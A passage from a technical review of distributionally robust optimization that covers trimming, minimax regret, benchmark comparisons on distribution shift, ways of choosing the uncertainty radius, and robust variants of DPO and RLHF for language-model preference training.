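For five recordings with losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 2.0, setting $\epsilon = 0.2$ drops the last one. With a weight cap of 2, this lowers the worst-case loss from 1.02 to 0.35. Dropping the recording is an improvement if it had a bad transcript, but if its speaker had a rare accent, the method no longer protects someone it was meant to help.

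Zhai and colleagues prove that if $\epsilon$ is at least the true share of bad examples, the trimmed method comes close to the lowest possible worst-case loss on clean data. The remaining gap depends on how rare very large losses are. In the most favourable case, it approaches the order of $\epsilon$ for CVaR but only $\sqrt\epsilon$ for the chi-square ball. They also give examples in which no method using only the contaminated data can improve on these orders. The gap is larger for the chi-square ball because its adversary can put more weight on a tiny group than CVaR's weight cap allows.

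They then compared the methods on COMPAS, the CelebA photographs and the CivilComments online comments. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Worst-case accuracy is the lowest among 4 overlapping groups in COMPAS and 16 in each of the other two datasets.

| Method | COMPAS, average | COMPAS, worst | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst | Comments, average | Comments, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
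| ERM | 69.3 | 68.8 | 95.0 | 53.9 | 92.0 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.5 | 68.2 | 82.8 | 66.4 | 89.1 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with trimming | 69.4 | 69.1 | 92.9 | 72.2 | 90.5 | 68.0 |
| Chi-square | 67.9 | 67.3 | 83.9 | 67.8 | 90.1 | 65.6 |
| Chi-square with trimming | 69.6 | 69.2 | 82.2 | 68.3 | 90.1 | 67.2 |

Trimming helps CVaR most. On CelebA it recovers 10 of the 12 points of average accuracy that CVaR had lost, and worst-group accuracy rises as well. For the chi-square ball the benefit is doubtful. Trimming lowered its average accuracy on CelebA by 1.7 points, and the worst-group gain of 0.6 points is well within the uncertainty of about 2 to 3 points, although Zhai and colleagues write that trimming improves both measures on all the datasets. On COMPAS the methods perform almost equally well.

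Trimming also reduced the instability but did not remove it. On CelebA, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across passes was 21.5 points for CVaR, 16.8 for CVaR with trimming and 8.6 for ERM. Because accuracy varied this much, the results depend heavily on which pass is kept, and Zhai and colleagues used group labels to choose it.

The smallest of the 16 groups in CelebA makes up about 0.8% of the training data. The stability tests used $\epsilon = 0.01$, so trimming could in principle discard the whole group. In a separate test, worst-group accuracy peaked at $\epsilon = 0.005$ and dropped at larger values. Zhai and colleagues suggest that about 0.5% of the data may be noise. Larger values may instead begin to remove minority examples along with the noise, and the accuracy figures are consistent with both explanations.

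### Losses that no model can avoid

Some examples have correct labels and are still unpredictable. For labelled groups, Słowik and Bottou's remedy was to subtract the lowest risk achievable on each group. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, do this for every distribution in the uncertainty set. The regret of a model on a distribution $Q$ is its expected loss minus the lowest expected loss that any available model achieves on $Q$:

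$$\mathrm{Regret}_Q(\theta) = \mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta;z)] - \min_{\theta'}\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta';z)].$$

Minimax regret training then minimises the largest regret over the set.

Agarwal and Zhang illustrate the difference with two groups. The target is always 0.1 in the first group, and is 0 or 1 with equal probability in the second. The model must predict the same number for everyone, either 0.3 or 0.6, and the loss is the squared error.

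| Prediction | Loss, steady group | Loss, noisy group | Regret, steady group | Regret, noisy group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

DRO selects 0.6 over 0.3 because the largest loss is smaller at 0.6 (0.26 rather than 0.29). This choice lowers the loss in the noisy group by 0.03 but raises it in the steady group by 0.21. Minimax regret selects 0.3 instead.

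The contrast is sharper if the model may choose any number $a$. The losses are then $(a-0.1)^2$ in the steady group and $0.25 + (a-0.5)^2$ in the noisy group. DRO picks 0.5, the mean of the noisy group, and would still do so if the steady group's value were 0.2 or 0.3. Minimax regret picks 0.3, halfway between the two means.

Regret can also lead to a worse choice, as another of their examples shows (with 0.51 standing for "slightly more than 0.5"):

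| Model | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret picks B, though C is only 0.01 worse on the first group and 0.5 better on the second. This happens because model A does perfectly on the first group, which gives both B and C a large regret there. Agarwal and Zhang suggest that overfitting could produce such a situation in practice.

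Minimising worst-case regret also takes more computation than DRO, because the learner needs the best model for each distribution in the set. The computation required by the proposed algorithm grows in proportion to the number of distributions and to the square of the number of examples, $n$. However, the statistical guarantee can be stronger. For squared loss and a convex class of models, the worst-case regret approaches its lowest achievable value at a rate of $w/n$, where $w$ is the largest likelihood ratio in the set, while the worst-case loss under DRO cannot in general approach its minimum faster than $1/\sqrt n$.

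Using regret instead of loss does not solve the problem of mislabelled examples if the adversary can select examples one by one. Suppose the labels are coin tosses and the adversary puts all the weight on the examples the model got wrong. A flexible enough model could have predicted those labels, so the best achievable loss on that selection is near zero and the regret is almost as large as the loss. Subtracting the unavoidable loss makes sense only when the adversary chooses among distributions that could actually occur, such as labelled groups.

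### Robust training on real shifts

In simulations the experimenter chooses the shift. Two benchmarks from 2021, WILDS and DomainBed, compared ERM, group DRO and other methods on the same shifts, such as those between hospitals or image styles. No method reliably beat well-tuned ERM on either benchmark.

Later benchmarks used tabular data (rows of named variables, such as census or medical records), which suit DRO well because simple models often do well on them. The main competitors on such data are tree ensembles, such as XGBoost, which combine many decision trees. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 kinds of model, including DRO, group DRO and tree ensembles, on 15 prediction tasks. Accuracy before the shift and the change in label proportions together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy after the shift,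 which leaves little for the training objective to explain. But the change in label proportions is the same for every model on a given task, so the 99% figure has to come from comparing different tasks and could hide differences between models on a single task.

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 22 methods, with 200 settings each, on census, traffic accident and taxi data. When single shifts were examined separately, accuracy on the original data predicted accuracy after the shift much better for some shifts than for others. Among income-prediction models trained on young Californians and tested on older ones, original accuracy accounted for 84% of the variation in accuracy after the shift, compared with 19% among models trained in California and tested in Puerto Rico.

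They attribute this to the kind of shift. In 87% of 169 pairs of places or periods where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, a change in the relation between inputs and label caused more than half of the drop. Weighting existing examples imitates this kind of shift, called concept shift, least well. The ranking of methods changed from shift to shift. Tree ensembles were competitive but still lost a good deal of accuracy, and the results of DRO varied widely with its settings.

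The largest improvement in Liu and colleagues' case study came from adding a variable for how well each person speaks English. It raised the accuracy of an XGBoost model of income from 71.4% to 79.7% in Puerto Rico, but only from 81.7% to 81.8% in California, so testing only in California would have given no reason to collect it. Reweighting the original records could not have supplied the missing information, whatever the radius of the uncertainty set.

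The expanded version of the study, published in 2026 as *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* with Tianyu Wang as first author, covers 8 datasets, 172 pairs of distributions, 45 methods and 90,000 combinations of method and settings. It finds that robust methods do no better than ordinary ones on these shifts, and that the type of model and how carefully it is tuned affect performance more than the uncertainty set or its radius. This is the broadest recent comparison, and its results clearly weigh against using DRO by default on tabular data. The results are less informative about images and text, where people usually label what they can see in the input and the relation between input and label is more stable.

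### The worst case and the shift that occurs

These results do not contradict DRO's guarantee, which concerns only the worst distribution in the uncertainty set. Suppose a speech recogniser trained with ERM has losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 on three accents, and one trained with DRO has losses of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The DRO recogniser has the lower worst-case loss. But if everyone who uses the system has the second accent, the ERM recogniser still has the lower loss, even though the shift is large and the uncertainty set includes it.

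Li and colleagues put the trade-off into a bound on the excess loss in the new environment, meaning the loss above the lowest achievable there. Let $d$ be the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions, and $K$ the Lipschitz constant of the loss. For ERM the bound contains the term $Kd$. For DRO with radius $r$ it contains

$$K\max(d - r,\,0) + C(r),$$

where $C(r)$ is the price of preparing for the worst and grows with $r$. The first term disappears once the radius reaches the true distance, and any further increase only adds to the price. (Both expressions are upper limits, so a smaller one does not prove a smaller loss.)

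Li and colleagues simulated a shop with two products. Running out of the second product costs more, so the robust solution stocks more of it. They then shifted average demand by a known amount in 500 random directions. DRO did better than ERM when demand for the second product rose, and could do worse when demand for the first rose. DRO came out ahead overall because shortages of the second product are so expensive that its gains were larger than its losses.

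In a larger example, the planner knew that demand would rise at all ten stores, but not by how much. Stock ordered in advance cost 5 per unit and emergency orders cost 30. When the planner assumed too large a rise, DRO filled the stores early, and the total cost was substantially higher than with ERM, even though the planner was right about the direction of the change.

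## Choosing how much shift to simulate

Choosing the radius requires information beyond the training data, because those data alone cannot show how far future data will differ from them. Much of the theory on choosing it deals with sampling error rather than distribution shift, and sampling error requires a far smaller radius.

### A radius for sampling error and a radius for shift

The average loss on $n$ examples differs by chance from the expected loss under $P$, and a small uncertainty set can allow for this difference. For a fixed model, the worst-case loss over a chi-square ball of radius $\rho$ is the average plus $\sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}$. Setting $\rho = 1.35/n$ makes the added term 1.645 standard errors, which gives the usual 95% upper confidence limit on the expected loss. This radius can shrink in proportion to $1/n$ because more data make the average more precise, but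 a radius chosen to simulate shift has to stay fixed as $n$ grows, as Duchi and Namkoong stress.

The table compares the two for losses with a variance of 0.5. The fixed radius is just large enough to include a rise in the rarer accent's share from 10% to 30%.

| Purpose | Examples | Radius $\rho$ | Added to the average loss | Largest share a 10% group can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | 1,000 | 0.00135 | 0.037 | 11.6% |
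| Sampling error | 100,000 | 0.0000135 | 0.0037 | 10.2% |
| Shift | 1,000 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 30% |
| Shift | 100,000 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 30% |

Someone who uses the shrinking radius to prepare for a shift gets little protection with 1,000 examples and almost none with 100,000.

With Wasserstein balls, a radius meant to cover sampling error is easier to mistake for a fixed radius, because it can shrink very slowly as the dataset grows. According to the review by Li and colleagues, the standard guarantee uses a radius of order $n^{-1/\max(2,m)}$ for $n$ samples of $m$-dimensional data. With ten dimensions, a hundred times more data reduces this radius by a factor of only 1.6. For linear models and some other structured cases, a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$ is enough, and the same increase in data reduces it tenfold.

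### Why ordinary validation favours ERM

The usual way to set a hyperparameter is to hold out a random part of the data and keep the value with the best accuracy there. Duan and colleagues point out that using a random split assumes nothing will shift. The held-out average estimates the expected loss under $P$, which ERM also tries to minimise. With plenty of data, a radius of zero will therefore score at least as well as any other, however large the shift in use turns out to be. With little data, a small positive radius may score better because it reduces overfitting, so ordinary validation fits the radius to sampling error rather than shift.

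Scoring candidate models by worst-case loss doesn't solve the problem of choosing a radius. If each model is scored over its own ball, the smallest ball gets the best score, because enlarging a ball never lowers the worst-case loss. Scoring every model over the same ball avoids this, but someone still has to choose that ball's size. Hu and colleagues proved that if the score is the error rate, the worst case over any f-divergence ball ranks models in the same order as their ordinary error. Validation can help set the radius only if the validation data come from a different source than the training data or have group labels.

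### What happens to the bound as the radius grows

Suppose that the Wasserstein distance $d$ between the old and new environments is known. In full, apart from sampling error, Li and colleagues' bound on the DRO model's excess loss is

$$K\max(d-r,\,0) + C(r) + (J_{\text{old}} - J_{\text{new}}).$$

The first term is the Lipschitz constant $K$ times the distance that the uncertainty set leaves uncovered. The penalty $C(r)$ is the most that a shift within the ball can raise the loss of the best model for the old environment. $J_{\text{old}}$ and $J_{\text{new}}$ are the lowest achievable losses in the two environments, and their difference is the same for every method. Setting $r = 0$ gives the bound for ERM. The formula leaves out sampling error, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ and does not depend on $r$.

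In an example from the same paper, every old observation is $z = 1$ and every new observation is $z = 2$, so the distance between the old and new data is 1. The model is a number $x$ between 0 and 1, with loss $|1 - xz|$, so $K = 1$. The best model is $x = 1$ for the old data and $x = 0.5$ for the new. Each has zero loss on its own data, so the last term of the bound is zero.

| Radius $r$ | Distance still uncovered | Penalty $C(r)$ | Bound | Model DRO picks | Actual excess loss |
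|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | $x = 1$ | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | $x = 1$ | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | any $x$ (a tie) | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | $x = 0$ | 1 |

The worst-case loss of a model is $1 - x + rx$, so DRO picks $x = 1$ for any radius below 1 and $x = 0$ for any radius above 1. Between $r = 0$ and $r = 1$, the penalty cancels all the gain from covering more of the distance. At $r = 2$ the bound doubles, but the actual loss is no higher than ERM's. Even a user who knows the exact distance has no reason to prefer $x = 0.5$, because the data could equally have moved to $z = 0$, where every model has a loss of 1.

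The bound looks more helpful if the best old model's loss rises more slowly than $K$ allows. At half that rate, with the rest unchanged, the penalty is $r/2$ and the four bounds become 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 1, with the lowest value at the true distance. But this doesn't show that DRO with $r = 1$ beats ERM, because the same bound holds for ERM with unlimited data. Moving from the old data to the distribution in the ball nearest the new one raises the ordinary model's loss by at most $C(r)$, and continuing to the new distribution adds at most $K\max(d-r, 0)$. The bound therefore describes a trade-off in guarantees, and a user who chooses $r$ to minimise it may still get a worse model than ERM would give. The user also rarely knows $d$ in practice.

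### Fixing a tolerated loss instead

Robust satisficing, which Long and colleagues proposed in 2023, asks the user for a tolerated loss instead of a radius. The user sets a level $\tau$, equal to the lowest achievable training loss plus a tolerance $\epsilon$. The method then looks for the model with the smallest $k$ such that, for every distribution $Q$,

$$\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta;z)] \le \tau + k\,W(Q, \hat P),$$

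where $\hat P$ is the empirical distribution. No distribution is outside the set, but the loss may be higher on distributions farther away. In the bound of Li and colleagues, $kd + \epsilon$ replaces DRO's first two terms, and $k$ never exceeds $K$.

In the one-number example, a tolerance of 0.5 gives $x = 0.5$, the best model for the new data. If the data don't shift, this model's loss is 0.5 and ERM's is 0. If the data move to $z = 4$, the losses rise to 1 and 3, respectively.

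The two methods are closely related. Li and colleagues cite a result by Wang and colleagues (2025) that, for convex problems with Wasserstein distance, each tolerance has a matching radius that yields the same model. In the example, every tolerance between 0 and 1 corresponds to $r = 1$. The choice between the methods therefore depends mainly on which number the user can set more reliably.

Li and colleagues compare the methods with two kinds of partial information. If users know the size of the shift but not its direction, they can set DRO's radius to that size, and set the tolerated loss in robust satisficing to the highest loss the ERM model could have at that distance. The penalties are then about equal, but the bound for robust satisficing contains an extra $kd$, so DRO has the better bound. If users know the direction but have to guess the size, robust satisficing has the better bound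 when the guess is far too small, meaning at most a fraction $1 - k/K$ of the true distance (40% if $k = 0.6K$). For guesses that are right or too large, the theory doesn't show which method is better.

Their simulations mostly agree. In the shop with two products, they let the adversary change only average demand, because an unrestricted Wasserstein ball would leave the order unchanged. When the size of the shift was known and its direction was random, DRO had lower losses overall than robust satisficing, which did worse than ERM. When the direction was known, they varied the assumed shift from a third of the true size to four times the true size. If demand rose mainly for the product with costlier shortages, both methods could beat ERM after a large underestimate, and robust satisficing could beat DRO, but DRO did better after an overestimate. If demand rose mainly for the other product,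 robust satisficing got worse quickly as the assumed shift grew, and DRO also did worse than ERM after large overestimates.

In the ten-store example, the comparison also depends on the cost of advance orders. At 5 per unit, robust satisficing was cheaper than DRO after large underestimates and after overestimates. At 20 per unit, DRO stocked more cautiously and could be cheaper. These are all inventory problems with roughly normal demand, so they offer little guidance on which method to use for a classifier.

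### Using what is known about the target

Sutter, Krause and Kuhn (2021), in *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*, call learning under an arbitrary unknown shift "hopeless" in general, so they start from partial facts about the target distribution. For example, researchers whose heart disease study recruited mostly older men may know the average age of the general population. The method finds the distribution closest to the training data in KL divergence that agrees with such facts, and centres the uncertainty set there. For a speech recogniser whose users will have the rarer accent 30% of the time, this gives the importance weights of 3 and 0.78.

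The radius then has to cover only sampling error. To leading order, the true loss exceeds the worst-case value with probability $e^{-\rho n}$, so limiting that probability to 5% requires a radius of about $3/n$, or 0.003 for 1,000 examples and 0.00003 for 100,000. This approximation is optimistic for small samples. If an observation can take ten values, the exact bound requires radii of 0.072 and 0.0012 respectively. A more serious risk is that the target differs in ways the known facts don't cover. If the new users also speak in noisier rooms, the centre is wrong and such a small radius gives almost no protection.

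In a similar approach, Cai, Jiang and Li (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization*, use unlabelled inputs from the place of use to estimate the likelihood ratio for planning problems with uncertain costs. They then reweight past cases to find a range of costs that contains the true one with a chosen probability in the new environment. If the estimated ratio is exact, the error in that probability is at most (largest ratio ÷ smallest ratio) ÷ (number of cases + 1). With 1,000 cases and ratios between 0.78 and 3, this limit is 0.4 percentage points. The user has to assume that the relation between inputs and costs stays the same, because a change in it cannot be detected from unlabelled inputs.

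### Groups, small samples and splits by outcome

Without any data from the target, the simplest choice is a weight cap based on the smallest subpopulation to protect, expressed as a fraction $\alpha$ of the population. Choosing $\alpha$ requires only a policy judgement and does not depend on the size of the dataset, but its effect on training does. At $\alpha = 1\%$, the worst-case loss is an average over 1,000 examples in a dataset of 100,000, but over only 10 in a dataset of 1,000, where a few wrong labels can account for most of the loss. The cap also allows the simulated target to consist entirely of that subpopulation, even if nobody expects such a shift.

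If the validation data have group labels, the amount of shift can be chosen by keeping the setting with the best worst-group accuracy. In the tests by Idrissi and colleagues, this made a large difference to group DRO. The labels have to cover the groups whose shares will change, and small groups make the choice unreliable. If a group has 20 validation examples and the model's true accuracy on it is 80%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 9 percentage points, so the best score among 50 settings is partly due to chance.

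Duchi and Namkoong consider the choice of divergence and radius an open question, but they offer two heuristics and test them in simulations. One uses a small sample from a population that is worse off than average. In their test, a blend of two rules linked each example's inputs to its outcome, and the blend was set by a number $G$ between 0 and 1 that was rarely near 0. They trained on 1,000 examples, then kept the exponent and radius with the lowest error on 100 extra examples with $G = 0.5$. The chosen model did well at $G = 0$, with little loss in average performance, even though the extra sample came from a quite different group.

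This test favours the heuristic because the extra sample came from $G = 0.5$, the midpoint, and the model for that value has the lowest worst-case loss over all values of $G$. The average value of $G$ in the simulation is 0.6, so ERM learns approximately the rule for $G = 0.6$, and a sample with $G = 0.8$ would have led the heuristic to select ERM. In practice, nobody knows whether the available sample differs from the average in the same direction as the group that needs protection. Adding such a sample to the training data is also worth considering, because 60 typed digits helped ERM more than robust training did in the earlier experiment.

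The other heuristic requires no extra data. It sorts the training examples by outcome into five equal groups, from highest to lowest, and holds out 20% of each. After training on the rest, it keeps the setting with the lowest loss on the worst of the five held-out sets. In a simulation where 10% of the data followed a different rule, this improved results on that minority and reduced average performance very little. In the simulation with blended rules, Duchi and Namkoong found the choice balanced but somewhat conservative.

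Sorting by outcome works less well when outcomes are noisy. Suppose the outcome is a predictable part plus noise, both standard normal. The top fifth then contains many examples whose noise was positive, so even the true rule has a mean squared error of 1.59 there, compared with 1.00 overall and 0.51 in the middle fifth. Predictions that are 37% too steep lower the error in the top fifth to 1.37 but raise the overall error to 1.14. The heuristic would therefore rank them above the true rule. The simulations contained very little noise, so they didn't expose this problem. The groups may also be irrelevant, since the people a shift affects may not have unusually high or low outcomes.

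### Past shifts as a guide

An organisation with data from several periods or sites can measure how much the datasets differ. Duan and colleagues suggest the proxy A-distance, which comes from training a classifier to tell two datasets apart. If the classifier's error on new examples is $e$, the distance is $2(1-2e)$, which is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it is always right. For the shift from 10% to 30%, the best classifier that uses only accent has an error of 0.4, so the distance is also 0.4.

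This number does not convert into a radius. With large datasets of equal size, a distance of $a$ implies a chi-square divergence of at least $a^2/2$, which is 0.08 for the accents, but the true value is 0.22. The distance can also be a poor guide to how much a shift matters. A classifier may perfectly separate two sets of recordings by a faint hum from a new microphone, even if the hum does not affect transcription. Conversely, a classifier that sees only the inputs cannot detect when customers who look the same as before behave differently.

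A more direct test leaves out one period or region at a time, trains on the others and checks how each setting does on the one left out. Duan and colleagues tuned their own version of DRO this way. Its average score for the retailer's customers, on the same ranking measure as before, was 0.689, compared with 0.659 for ERM. For deaths in intensive care, with each of four American regions left out in turn, its average score was 0.914, compared with 0.852 for ERM. These gains reflect both the training method and the tuning, and the comparison does not separate their effects.

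With three training regions, each setting is chosen using only three examples of a shift. Averaging the results also favours the setting that suits a typical past shift, which may be milder than the next one. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that a model can degrade as much as one trained with ERM when the real shift goes beyond the range of the training domains. For the retailer, for example, no month before the promotion resembled what followed.

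### Plotting average against worst-case loss

The last approach is to train at several radii and see how much performance is lost with each increase in robustness. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) argues that DRO traces a nearly optimal frontier between performance and robustness as the uncertainty set grows, and that one can pick the set's size from this frontier. It measures robustness by worst-case sensitivity, which Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2020) define in *Worst-case sensitivity* as the rate at which the worst-case loss starts to rise as the set grows from size zero. Each kind of uncertainty set has its own sensitivity, which corresponds to the penalty that a small set adds to the average loss.

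A version that uses the loss on one group is easier to read. In the earlier task of choosing one point for data with 90% around 0 and 10% around 10, the squared distances to the centres are:

| Estimate | Average loss | Loss on the small group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ERM) | 9 | 81 |
| 2 | 10 | 64 |
| 3 | 13 | 49 |
| 4 | 18 | 36 |
| 5 (fully robust) | 25 | 25 |

The first step away from ERM worsens the average result by 1 and improves the small group's result by 17. The last step worsens the average by 7 and improves the small group's result by 11. Someone looking at this plot would probably stop at 2 or 3, whereas ordinary validation would select 1.

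Making the plot requires validation data and a way to measure the worst case, and its shape depends on which uncertainty set or group defines that worst case. The plot also doesn't show whether the shift will happen. In this example, an estimate of 2 is best if the small group will make up 20% of future data, and 3 is best if it will make up 30%. Choosing a point on the curve because it looks like a good trade-off therefore amounts to guessing the size of the shift.

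## Robust training of language models and its limits for alignment

A language model first learns to predict text, and post-training then teaches it to give the kind of answers people want. Post-training uses much less data, often a fixed set of human judgements, so its results depend heavily on how well those judgements match the model's eventual users and tasks. Researchers have recently applied DRO to most stages of this process. The largest models in the experiments below have about 9 billion (9B) parameters, which is small by current standards.

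### Training on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps. The language model first learns to imitate good example answers. It then writes two answers to each of many prompts, people choose the better one, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred answers higher. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores.

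The reward model usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers an answer with reward $r_1$ to one with reward $r_2$ with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. If the first answer's reward is one point higher, this probability is 73%. The last step also penalises the KL divergence between the new model's answers and those of a reference model, usually the model from the first step. Unlike a DRO radius, which limits how far the data may shift, this penalty limits how far the model moves from the reference model.

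Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. For a prompt $s$ with preferred answer $a^+$ and rejected answer $a^-$, the loss is

$$\ell = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid s)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^-\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid s)}\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to an answer, and $\beta$ controls how closely the two stay together. At the start the models are identical, so every pair has a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. With $\beta = 0.1$, making the preferred answer four times likelier and the rejected one half as likely lowers the loss to 0.59.

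DPO minimises an average loss over a dataset, so DRO can replace that average with a worst case. The distribution may shift because users send different prompts or prefer different answers to the same prompt. Task difficulty also shifts during training, as problems that were hard for the model become easy.

### A change in preferences

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of someone asking for advice about stress at work. If the people who supplied the training data liked comforting answers, DPO produces a comforting model, even if its users would rather have practical advice. Xu and colleagues instead optimise for the worst-case joint distribution of prompts, answers and choices within a KL or Wasserstein ball.

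Their KL version gives pair $i$ a weight proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$. In practice it fixes the temperature $\tau$, at values from 1 down to 0.005, and lets the radius vary. At 0.005, a pair whose loss is 0.01 higher than another's gets 7.4 times the weight, and a difference of 0.1 raises the ratio to nearly 500 million. The hardest pair therefore gets practically all the weight at this temperature unless the losses are almost equal.

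The Wasserstein version adds a gradient penalty to the DPO loss. The penalty approximates the effect of a small Wasserstein ball and is multiplied by a coefficient $\rho_o$. The theory behind this approximation assumes a radius that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, which suits sampling error. Xu and colleagues instead tune $\rho_o$ freely, using values from 0.005 to 100, so it does not correspond to a known size of shift.

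Both versions may need more data than DPO. Xu and colleagues prove error bounds for models whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, up to a normalising constant. The error in the fitted parameters shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for DPO. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many examples, instead of four times as many for DPO. They leave open whether a better analysis would give the same rate as DPO.

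In the first experiment, GPT-2 was trained on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, with a 10% weight on anger, and then tested with weights on anger from 0 to 100%. DPO did best near the training mixture and got much worse as the weight on anger increased, while both robust versions of DPO stayed fairly stable. In a second test, with a 1B Llama model, both robust versions beat DPO on five measures of answer quality, three of which were not used in training.

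The third test used standard benchmarks of ability. These are some of the scores, as fractions of the maximum:

| Model | Method | Following instructions | Mathematics | Multi-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | DPO | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Llama 1B | KL, $\tau = 0.05$ | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Llama 1B | Wasserstein, $\rho_o = 0.01$ | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3B | DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
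| Llama 3B | KL, $\tau = 0.005$ | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3B | Wasserstein, $\rho_o = 0.005$ | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Llama 8B | DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| Llama 8B | KL, $\tau = 0.01$ | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

On the three other benchmarks, the differences from DPO were at most 4 points. The KL version got much better at following instructions, but it lost 8 points in multi-step reasoning at 8B. The comparison does not include the models before preference training, so a mathematics score of 0.03 for an 8B model might mean that DPO damaged a skill the model already had and the KL version damaged it less. A reward model supplied the preferences in all three experiments, so none of them tests a shift between real groups of people.

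### Minority preferences and wrong labels

Suppose a model gives answer A a 90% chance of being preferred to answer B, and annotators chose B in 10% of the training pairs. The loss is 0.11 on the pairs where they chose A and 2.30 on those where they chose B. With KL weights at temperature 1, each B pair counts nine times as much as an A pair, so the B pairs get half the total weight. Training then pushes the model towards treating the two answers as equally good. This is sensible if the annotators who chose B really prefer it, but not if they clicked the wrong button. As with rare accents and bad transcripts, the loss does not distinguish the two cases.

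Xu and colleagues therefore distinguish their aim from robustness to noisy labels. Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) assume that a known fraction of the preference labels is wrong and correct the DPO loss for it. Wu and colleagues (2025) also use distributional robustness with DPO, but to handle erroneous pairs in the training data. Good results on data with deliberately flipped labels are not evidence that a model will suit a new population. If the data come with group labels, whole groups can be weighted instead, as Ramesh and colleagues (2024) do for DPO, because a few wrong labels have less effect on a group's average loss.

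### A change in prompts

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prepare for a change in the prompts by using a total variation ball, whose radius $\rho$ is the share of probability the adversary may move. At $\rho = 0.2$, a type of prompt that makes up 10% of the training data can rise to 30%. The adversary can also move that 20% from the easiest examples to the hardest one. On five equally weighted examples with losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 2.0, this raises the average loss from 0.6 to 0.98. At $\rho = 1$, the training loss depends only on the hardest example in each batch.

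They apply these weights when training the reward model and again during reinforcement learning, and they also have a robust version of DPO. Starting from a 2B model, they trained on 400,000 preference pairs and tested on benchmarks from other sources. The DPO columns include a test set from the same source as the training data. Scores are in per cent:

| Radius | Reward model, RewardBench | DPO, same source | DPO, HHH Alignment | DPO, MT-Bench |
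|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 71.8 | 60.9 | 69.0 | 61.2 |
| 0.1 | 72.9 | 61.3 | 69.0 | 62.1 |
| 0.2 | 73.3 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.6 |
| 0.4 | 74.7 | 61.5 | 66.7 | 67.0 |
| 0.6 | 71.9 | 63.3 | 68.5 | 67.2 |
| 0.8 | 73.3 | 65.6 | 70.8 | 68.2 |
| 1.0 | 73.4 | 65.1 | 56.5 | 64.7 |

Almost all of the reward model's improvement at its best setting, $\rho = 0.4$, came from one of the seven subsets in the reasoning category, where accuracy rose from 47.7% to 71.1%. None of the other six changed by more than about 3 points. For DPO, the score on data from the training source also rose, from 60.9% to 65.6%. Preparing for a shift should not help on data from the same source, so the extra weight on hard pairs probably improved training in some other way. At $\rho = 1$, the score on HHH Alignment, a test of helpful, honest and harmless answers, fell by 12.5 points.

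The reinforcement learning experiment used only 5,000 examples. The average RewardBench score rose from 48.7% to 52.3% at $\rho = 0.1$, but was only 48.8% at $\rho = 0.6$. One reasoning subset again improved greatly, from 14.1% to 38.3% at $\rho = 0.1$, but this time the other six reasoning subsets all got worse.

Mandal and colleagues also offer a convergence guarantee, which relies on a bound on how much a batch can understate the worst-case loss. This bound cannot hold for every distribution. Suppose one example in a hundred million has a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0. At $\rho = 0.2$, the true worst-case loss is 0.2. A batch of 10,000 almost never contains the bad example, so its worst-case loss is nearly always 0. The gap is then 0.2, which exceeds the stated bound of about 0.15. A total variation ball puts no fixed cap on how much the weight of a rare example can be multiplied,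 so training in batches cannot prepare a model for every distribution in the ball.

### Groups defined by what the model can solve

A program can check the answers to mathematics problems, so human judges aren't needed. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) build on GRPO, a standard method for such problems. The model writes four answers to each problem and gets a reward of 1 for each correct answer and −1 for each wrong one. GRPO subtracts the problem's average reward from each answer's reward, divides the result by the standard deviation, and makes the better-scoring answers more likely.

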